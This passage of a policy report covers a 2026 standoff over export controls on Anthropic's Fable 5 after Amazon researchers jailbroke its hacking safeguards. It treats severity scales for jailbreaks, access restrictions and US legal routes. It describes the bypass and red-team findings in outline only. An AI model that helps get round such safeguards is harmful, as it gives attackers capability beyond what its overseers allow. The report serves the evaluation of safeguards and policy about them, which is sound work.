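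Sacks rejected any connection to the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two matters were completely unrelated. Some of the government's conduct supports their denials. It had approved 111 organisations for Mythos in the weeks before the order, which would be odd if it wanted to ruin Anthropic. It also lifted the controls in under three weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, so officials were by then putting pressure on Anthropic's main competitor as well.

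Personal hostility may have played a part even without a plan to retaliate. The officials who spoke to Axios repeatedly brought up Anthropic's attitude. One said that some colleagues had argued for giving the company another chance and now felt that "they screwed us". Another source said that the solution might be a change of attitude. The officials were also annoyed that Anthropic had enlisted a security expert whose politics they disliked. Axios does not name the expert. These accounts suggest that a company on better terms with the White House might have got more than 90 minutes, but they do not show that the fear of foreign hackers was a pretext.

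People also suspected Amazon's motives, and some of its employees joked that the company had "snitched". But Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and would lose money if Anthropic failed. It also reported the bypass to Anthropic before telling the government. Amazon said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. Herrera and Nolan could not determine whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

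### How the controls ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal to restore access and create a joint method for judging when a jailbreak is dangerous.

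Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, for Mythos 5 only. In a letter to Anthropic, he let the company supply the model without a licence to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he also reserved the right to change the list or the terms at any time.

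The government released the less protected version first, to people it had approved, and kept the better protected one from the public for a few more days. That sequence would be a strange response to a jailbreak alone, but it makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who might receive the models.

On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that his department had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Access for foreign Glasswing partners was still under discussion.

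The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier, a much narrower measure than the unbreakable safeguards officials had reportedly demanded. According to Anthropic, it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. When the technique does get through, Anthropic expects the model's answers to lack the detail an attacker would need. Moussouris seems to have been right in predicting that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model worse for defenders, but wrong, at least for this specific technique, that no one could meaningfully fix it.

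Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the original and updated safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI said this of the original safeguards, that is awkward for Kessler, who named it as the source of the government's risk assessments. He could answer that even very strong safeguards are not enough for a model at this level, but that argument would also apply to the new classifier.

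Anthropic also promised to give government testers expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to the model's safeguards, before releasing it broadly. Anthropic staff will help with the testing. The company will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let officials test the fixes, and send them its threat reports before publication. It will also set up joint research teams and provide computing power for government tests. It has begun drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

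These commitments build on work Anthropic was already doing with the government, and Anthropic says the industry-wide standard it hopes for would be voluntary. But Kessler said at the July hearing that companies now know his bureau can restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignores the process in the June executive order.

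## How the seriousness of a jailbreak is judged

By the end of June 2026, Anthropic and the US government agreed that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had disagreed about how serious it was, and had no accepted method for settling the question. Anthropic pointed out that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act.

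Every model has some jailbreaks, so the existence of one shows little about how serious the risk is. A rule that withdrew every model that can be jailbroken would withdraw all models. In June, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security practitioners.

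The seriousness of a jailbreak depends largely on what the attacker could have used instead. If a free tool can write the same exploit as a jailbroken model, withdrawing the model makes the victim no safer. A restriction can only prevent the harm that the model adds beyond such alternatives. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking which tools a particular attacker already has and which bottleneck the model removes. Evaluators should then look for changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required, and ask whether the same ability also helps defenders.

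### Anthropic's test of the Amazon finding

Anthropic made this comparison by trying to reproduce the results in Amazon's report with less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit one of the flaws, and all eight models Anthropic tested could do the same. The other five were GPT-5.4 and four more Claude models, including the small Haiku 4.5. The Kimi result is probably the most important, because the Kimi K2 models are open-weight and no American order can withdraw them.

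Anthropic ran this test itself, and no outsider seems to have published a replication. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards, not whether other models can do the same work. Katie Moussouris's reading of Amazon's paper is the closest to an independent check, but she was judging the request, not testing other models.

The test supports the claim that what Amazon got out of Fable 5 gave attackers nothing new, but it doesn't show that the same wording would have been useless on harder code, where Fable 5's underlying model is much better than Opus 4.8. Amazon's researchers had used publicly known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and a task that even Haiku 4.5 can complete is too easy to show what a stronger model adds. Anthropic states that the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but its announcement describes no attempt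 to use the technique on harder targets.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

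| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
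| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that techniques a standard red-team effort would find fall between the extremes of discoverability. It also gives Anthropic's examples for the two ends of the overall scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless example of SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form) that anyone can find in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

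The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines the level. But if capability gain is zero, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how broad, easy or well known it is.

The scale needs this exception because it adds up points from different axes. Anthropic describes the scale as "logarithmic in spirit", which means that adding points represents multiplying risks. If each point tripled the risk (an invented figure), two points on one axis and one on another would make a jailbreak 3² × 3 = 27 times as serious. A zero on an axis would only multiply the risk by one, leaving it unchanged. Without the exception, a jailbreak that gave attackers nothing could therefore still reach a worrying total by being easy to use and well known.

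The total is a floor, and assessors may raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
- The developer has no fix in the near term, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental about the model.
- The jailbreak is materially worse in combination with other unfixed ones.

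A developer therefore can't argue a high total down afterwards, although it can still be generous to itself when scoring the axes.

Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the worst jailbreaks, it promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, but none of the four axes covers whether a jailbreak is in use.

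Security practitioners know this gap from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a model for scoring jailbreaks. According to Resilient Cyber, CVSS leaves out whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. Resilient Cyber wants jailbreak scores to reflect what the model can access, since a jailbroken customer service chatbot is a much smaller problem than a jailbroken agent running a company's servers. That is good advice for a company worried about its own chatbot, but it matters less for state-linked groups that rent a model and connect it to their own tools, as the group behind the 2025 Claude Code campaign did.

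### Log4Shell and the choice of baseline

Anthropic uses the Log4Shell flaw to show that the same jailbreak can deserve different scores at different times. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, software that many Java programs use to keep records. Researchers discovered it on 9 December 2021. *Log4j Zero-Day Vulnerability Response*, by the US non-profit CIS, gives an estimate of over 100 million affected copies worldwide and a CVSS rating of 10 out of 10.

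On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would rate as severe, but one that finds it today rates CJS-0 because attackers now have better alternatives to using the jailbreak. The flaw's CVSS rating is still 10 because CVSS measures the damage a flaw can do, not what someone gains by rediscovering it.

The example also shows why assessors must be able to raise a jailbreak's level. A technique that found Log4Shell and nothing else would score zero for breadth, even though in December 2021 that one flaw would have been enough for attacks around the world.

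A score that depends on other tools can go out of date quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones. If the same lag applied to hacking, a jailbreak with a large capability gain could fall to CJS-0 within a year, even if the developer fixed nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) compares static baselines, which stay fixed, with dynamic ones, which count only the risk a model adds to what is already available. The Forum is an industry-supported non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the congressional testimony of its executive director, Meserole (2026). A static baseline is clear and consistent, but it can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.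 A dynamic baseline avoids that problem but allows "risk creep", in which the danger grows through steps that each look small. For example, if ten releases each add 10% to what attackers can do, attackers end up with about 2.6 times the ability they started with (1.1 to the tenth power).

The Forum treats the choice between the two baselines as an open problem, but they seem to suit different decisions. An official deciding whether to withdraw one model should use the dynamic baseline, because withdrawing it can remove only what that model adds. If the question is whether the whole industry needs stricter rules, the official should prefer a static baseline, because victims bear the total harm.

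It is also unclear which tools belong in a dynamic baseline. Most of the models in Anthropic's test were hosted and had their own safeguards, so an attacker can count on them only if they answer the request or the attacker can jailbreak them too. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are cheap to jailbreak, so it is unrealistic to assume that a state can't use them. But including them would let one developer's poor safeguards lower the severity scores of jailbreaks of other developers' models.

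### CNAS's axes and other scales

CNAS proposed its own four axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic outlined its scale.

| CNAS axis | Range | Closest axis on Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | From one prompt, to many in one field, to many across several fields | Breadth, but only within hacking |
| Depth | From a single answer, to a conversation, to a long agentic task | None |
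| Unlocks | From minor or already available abilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | From one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt | Discoverability, and partly ease of weaponization |

Depth is a useful addition because an intrusion takes many steps. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, worked on single questions within hours, but AISI needed days to extend it to agentic tasks. An assessor would record that difference directly on CNAS's depth axis, but would have to reflect it in breadth or ease of weaponization on Anthropic's axes. However, CNAS gives no rule for combining its four axes, so two officials could give a jailbreak the same ratings and still disagree about whether to act.

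CNAS also proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency take over the judging. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the attacks and variants of them, test them on models from across the industry, and rate their severity. The government would then match its response to the rating. In June, such a process could have provided the independent comparison that both sides lacked.

Some schemes don't measure uplift. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, assesses a technique by how many models and vendors it affects, how easily people can redirect it to other subjects, and how good the resulting answers are. A technique that breaks ten models is therefore rated as more serious than one that breaks a single model. On Anthropic's scale, by contrast, the score falls if ten models will give the attacker the same answer. 0DIN's approach makes sense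 for deciding how many developers to warn, but it would be a poor basis for withdrawing one model because it doesn't show what the withdrawal would achieve.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

The scores below are an illustration. They do not come from Anthropic, Amazon or the government.

| Axis | Illustrative score | Reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | All eight other models could write the same demonstration | Finding flaws or writing exploits that other available models cannot |
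| Breadth | Low | It worked on several flaws, but only for reviewing and repairing code | Also helping with break-ins or movement through a network |
| Ease of weaponization | Medium | Describing the task differently takes little skill, but the researchers needed several manual steps to get test scripts | Producing a complete attack on the first try |
| Discoverability | High | Amazon found it within two days of release, and the idea is now public | Already near the top |

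The finding is rated CJS-0 because its score for capability gain, in the first row, is zero. If that score were even slightly higher, the other three scores would count and the total might reach low or medium. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on Anthropic's comparison with other models.

Some other facts could also have changed the result. If the technique had uncovered one serious, unknown flaw in widely used software, assessors could have raised the level for that alone. They could also have done so if Anthropic had been unable to fix the behaviour soon. (The draft does not make clear whether assessors may raise a level after a zero for capability gain has stopped the scoring. It would be strange if they couldn't, since the draft describes the calculated level as provisional.)

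Officials did not have the results of this comparison when they acted on 12 June, so a cautious official could reasonably have assumed some capability gain. But once testers have the prompts, running them on eight models probably takes hours or days, so waiting for the results would have done little harm compared with an 18-day shutdown.

### Attackers with a state's resources

Anthropic's scale covers all attackers, and some of its axes understate the danger from the strongest ones. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, but an intelligence service can pay for that work. Suppose, for simplicity, that all four axes run from 0 to 4. A secret jailbreak that offers the greatest possible gain across all types of hacking, but takes great skill to find and use, would score 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8 out of 16. To a service that already has it and employs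 people who can use it, it is about as valuable as a jailbreak that scores 16.

The reply is that severity also depends on how many people can use the jailbreak to do harm. A jailbreak that only two or three governments could find endangers fewer people than one that any criminal can copy from a website, so a developer with limited staff should probably fix the public one first. That is a sensible way for a developer to order repairs, but an official concerned only with foreign intelligence services should look mainly at the first two axes.

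Capability gain also means something different when the attackers are experts. The draft lowers that score if a technique produces many wrong answers, because the attacker then has to judge which ones are good. A state-linked team can often do this already, as the operators of the 2025 campaign did when they checked Claude's results.

Critics could also object that comparing abilities misses speed and scale. The hackers in that campaign used ordinary techniques, but Claude did much of the work. The draft partly addresses this, since a jailbreak that significantly speeds up experts can get the top score for capability gain. Mitchell likewise says the test is whether a technique exceeds what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs.

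Anthropic's published results for the Amazon finding show that other models could produce the same output, but not how often they did so or how much human help they needed. Suppose one model finds a flaw on its second attempt and another on its two-hundredth, and a person needs ten minutes to check each attempt. Both models can find the flaw, but the checking takes 20 minutes for the first and more than 33 hours for the second. For tasks as simple as Amazon's, the difference was probably small. For a long intrusion, it could account for most of the uplift. A fair test would give each model the same job and compare the time, cost and human work.

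### Who assigns the score

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, especially when a high score might lead to an export order. Outside researchers already complain about this. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, tests models for many of the leading developers before release. He and his co-authors write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act.

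Resilient Cyber expects the same credibility problem if AI companies own the scale, and would rather give it to an established standards group. It favors OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, which is developing a broader scoring system for flaws in AI. That project's founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as the article's author, who admits to being biased.

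Anthropic can answer that it drafted the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and that a published scale at least forces a developer to explain a low score. If Anthropic gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain, a critic can look for an available tool that does the same work and object if there isn't one. But the critic needs to see the jailbreak to do this, and Amazon's paper is still unpublished. Giving a government tester confidential access would solve this without revealing the technique to attackers. The tester would also face some pressure, however, since CAISI belongs to the department that issued the June order.

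By November the Frontier Model Forum had also proposed a rating system, similar to CVSS, that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, as Ferreira reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (2026). The criteria are close to Anthropic's, and the Forum's membership adds OpenAI and Meta to the four companies named in the original effort. The proposal does not commit the Forum's members to using the system. In late November Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft, and no government appears to have said publicly that it will base restrictions on either system.

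## Forms of restriction and their legal basis

Officials who think a jailbreak is serious have to choose how to keep the model from hackers. The options run from closing a single account to requiring an export licence for every foreign user. State-linked hackers don't identify themselves, so most of these measures rely on something easier to check, such as location, identity papers, employer or citizenship.

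### Account and country bans

An account ban is the only restriction that depends on what a user has done with the model. The developer imposes it, usually after its monitoring detects a suspicious pattern. It therefore affects few honest users, but it comes after at least some of the misuse.

Under a country ban, the developer refuses service in advance to people who appear to be in an excluded country, judging by signs such as their internet address or payment details. This is cheap to run, and ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that blocking by location is technically simpler than blocking by nationality. But location is weak evidence of who someone works for. A ban on China excludes many students and office workers, and it misses any Chinese hacker who seems to be connecting from Singapore.

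Both kinds of ban leave the judgement to a private company. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) points out that developers become gatekeepers who have to monitor users, judge their intentions and step in, although this may conflict with their commercial interests.

### Identity checks

A developer can also ask users to prove who they are. A passport check shows a customer's name and nationality but not their employer. It is weaker against states than against ordinary fraudsters, because a government can issue genuine passports in false names.

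Even a good identity check would flag far more honest users than state-linked hackers, because so few users are hackers. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 50 are state-linked hackers, and the check catches 90% of the hackers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45 hackers and about 100,000 honest users, so only about one flagged user in 2,200 would be a hacker. The developer would have to turn away all the flagged users or investigate each one. Identity checks are probably more useful for making banned accounts slow and expensive to replace than for identifying hackers.

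### Vetted access

Under vetted access, the developer admits only people and organisations it already has reason to trust, so it does not have to search for hackers. Checking a hundred known companies is much easier than screening millions of strangers. The idea dates back to at least 2019, when OpenAI released its early model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, according to RUSI.

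Anthropic has used vetted access in two ways. In April 2026 it kept Mythos Preview from the public, and in June it sold Fable 5 to everyone alongside Mythos 5, the vetted version of the same underlying model. The second arrangement serves many more people, but it makes the vetting depend on the classifiers. Anyone with a broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would have much of what Mythos 5 offers without applying for it. This was not possible in April because there was no public version to jailbreak.

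OpenAI also has tiers for security professionals, called Trusted Access for Cyber and GPT-5.5 Cyber. RUSI reports that some researchers with special access do not understand what kind of access they have or how far they may go in testing a model. It sees good reasons for tiers, such as matching the vetting to the risk, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what someone can do if they are denied access. However honest they are, independent researchers without a well-known employer would probably find it hardest to get access.

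Vetting an organisation also does not vet everyone who can reach its accounts. A partner may have an untrustworthy employee, a careless contractor or a worrying parent company. Anthropic ended access to Mythos for SK Telecom, a South Korean company whose parent company concerned US officials.

### Staged release at the government's request

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that in June 2026 two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

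A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees in a memo that this arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach and that he hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely a couple of weeks later.

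During a staged release, officials keep hackers out with a list of approved users, as in vetted access. The delay also gives testers time to find jailbreaks before millions of people can look for them. The protection ends at general release, when a hacker can sign up like anyone else, so the delay helps only if someone uses it to improve the safeguards or repair vulnerable software. The request to OpenAI had no legal force of its own, so the company could have refused, but what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier gave it a strong reason to comply.

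### The legal theory of the June letter

An export licence requirement is the heaviest of these measures, because a company that ignores it risks criminal penalties. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides who gets a licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Bloomberg published Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic on 16 June, so outside lawyers could examine its reasoning. The theory has four parts:

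1. **An "is informed" letter.** BIS can tell one company in writing that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation would normally need.
2. **Power over the technology.** The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, at 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
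3. **A dangerous recipient.** Under 15 C.F.R. 744.22, BIS can require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence user, or serve a military intelligence purpose, in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela.
4. **Deemed exports.** Under 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

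On this theory, Fable 5 is a controlled technology, letting a foreigner use it releases that technology, and the release is an export that could benefit a hostile intelligence service. Anthropic therefore needed a licence for each foreign user, wherever that user was.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, requiring licences for dealings with specific Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world, a breadth Just Security calls unprecedented.

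The third part of the theory is a poor fit for an order this broad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for fearing military intelligence use. But the rule applies to particular countries, and the order also covered people from countries such as Canada and Japan. Commerce could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer would hide their identity when applying for an account, so a ban limited to Chinese nationals would be easy to evade. That is a sensible practical point, but accepting it would let Commerce use a rule about a few countries to restrict people from any country.

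Treating the model as the controlled item also poses a difficulty. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before controlled an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers it learns in training) or its source code. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick identified no such item.

### Whether an answer releases the model

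Even if Fable 5 is a controlled technology, Commerce has to show that Anthropic releases it when someone sends a prompt and gets a reply. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that does not reveal the technology.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

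Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 and which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says the House considered the bill necessary because export controls have not traditionally covered such use. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

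Harvard Law Review expects the Commerce Department to respond by citing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If users can copy a model's abilities this way, giving them access may amount to a slow release of the technology. Anthropic has strengthened this argument by repeatedly warning that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models.

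The export rules already treat a similar case in a way that supports the critics. Computers run object code, which people mostly can't read, but an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to something like the readable source code that programmers write. The rules nevertheless exclude object code from deemed exports. Harvard Law Review doubts that the possibility of distillation should make model access a release when the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code one.

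Even if Anthropic's own complaints show that distillation is already happening, as Commerce could argue, this would at most justify controls on users who send enormous numbers of questions, not on foreign users who ask only a few. Distillation also has little to do with the reason officials gave for acting in June. A hacker who gets Fable 5 to write an exploit is using the model, not copying it, and a company that distils it may not need a jailbreak.

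Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the models' answers are the export. An exploit that helps someone build or use a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology, and the user would clearly have received it. This theory fits the government's fear much better. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any type of answer, and Harvard Law Review adds that a control on answers nobody has yet requested would again target potential access. Rozenshtein thinks this theory could support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. In that case, both the Amazon bypass and the dispute over how little it had unlocked would be legally relevant.

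The government's legal case is strongest for controlling the weights, which Rozenshtein describes as the actual technology. For a hosted model, though, a control on weights would affect only the developer's foreign employees, including some of the researchers the developer would need to fix a jailbreak. Those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted when he eased the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June.

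Anthropic's possible defences have problems too. Harvard Law Review mentions an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This exception is hard to reconcile with the argument that users never receive the model, because software that stays on Anthropic's servers has hardly been disseminated.

#### Other legal routes

Commerce could instead have put advanced models on its general list of controlled items. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have listed model weights, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could still use a temporary category, 0Y521, to publish technical thresholds for models that worry the government. Published thresholds would give every developer the same standard but would not settle whether remote use counts as an export.

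The Treasury Department's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia. They depend on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects the exchange of "informational materials". A court might put an AI model's answers in that category. According to the Harvard Law Review, this route is even legally weaker than export controls.

### Why a rule on nationality shut out everyone

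Lutnick's order applied to foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign connections would not have satisfied it. An internet address can suggest where someone is, but not whether they are American. Checking passports would not always have been enough either, because lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign under the export rules. Anthropic would have needed to know the immigration status of anyone with a foreign passport.

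Companies that build on a model also make compliance harder. An American customer may have foreign employees, as well as users with whom Anthropic has no direct contact. Anthropic would have had to get each customer to check all of these people. It had hours to comply and faced penalties for mistakes, so turning the models off was the safe choice. Reddie mentions that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the order's drawbacks obvious to Americans, but that doesn't mean Anthropic had a workable alternative that evening.

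The 26 June letter avoided the problem by naming organisations and covering both their American and foreign employees. That works for a hundred or so approved users, but not for a product on general sale.

### The lawsuit of 23 June

Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company, used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government in federal court in Washington. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it said was integral to building and running its platform. It argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and invoked the protection for informational materials.

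Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the remaining controls a week after the suit began. No ruling appears to be public, and a judge may find nothing left to decide now that the order is gone. No court is known to have decided whether a prompt and a reply amount to an export, and BIS could apply the same theory to another model.

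### Voluntary testing after the June executive order

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of advanced models, and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem. The voluntary 30-day preview in the 2 June executive order was supposed to provide at least the testing. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

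A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to RUSI, and the government sees them before any other outside partner. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September. A coalition from the left and the right has asked for it to be published. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large developers have read the framework, while developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview.

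Keeping a capability threshold secret might prevent adversaries from learning which abilities worry the government most. But a developer can't follow rules it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them evenly. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, which seems a fair description of how a developer would experience it. Testing is formally voluntary, but the official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that his bureau can restrict models whose developers ignore the process.

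In addition to this framework, six companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as self-regulation through independent audits and stronger internal controls. The accord is still nonbinding, but the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines for parts of it on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. If an auditor found that a company's safeguards were weak, the accord would not oblige the company to withdraw the model.

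### Bills that would let the government block a model

Congress could replace this arrangement with explicit powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar shortly before the June order. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, he wrote that the government should be able to block or deter a model's deployment if third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. But he wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

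By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
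| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Government approval needed before each advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and power for the Commerce Secretary to block unacceptably dangerous models |

Approval before release would not have been enough for a case like Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass only after the model launched. Officials who learn of such a jailbreak need the power to stop a model that is already on sale. The SAFE AI Act would make emergency halting orders available almost immediately, although most of its other measures would not start for 18 months. The Foundation for American Innovation says the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July also provided for suspending a model's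 development or deployment. That version included civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

These bills would avoid the export question because they regulate what a developer may release rather than what a foreigner may receive, so nobody would have to check users' nationality. The drawback is that a block would apply to everyone by design, whereas the June order did so only by accident. Officials would also still have to decide whether a particular jailbreak makes a model unacceptably dangerous. Without a rule for comparing the jailbroken model with other available tools, they could repeat the June argument even under a better statute.

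A September Senate draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies and a provision to override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. If so, it would at least make the approach public and give companies a statute to rely on in court.

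### Anthropic's hold on new releases

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. The pause is part of a wider slowdown that also delays training of the company's next model. He did not attribute the slowdown to any incident.

The November pause is consistent with Anthropic's objection in June to recalling models over one narrow jailbreak, because the pause concerns future models and the general quality of the filters. But by pausing, Anthropic concedes part of the government's case, that a model can be too capable for the safeguards available to it. A voluntary pause needs no legal theory or test of nationality. But it binds only Anthropic, which can end it whenever it judges its filters good enough, and a hacker can turn to a competitor's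 new model in the meantime.

### Rules in the European Union

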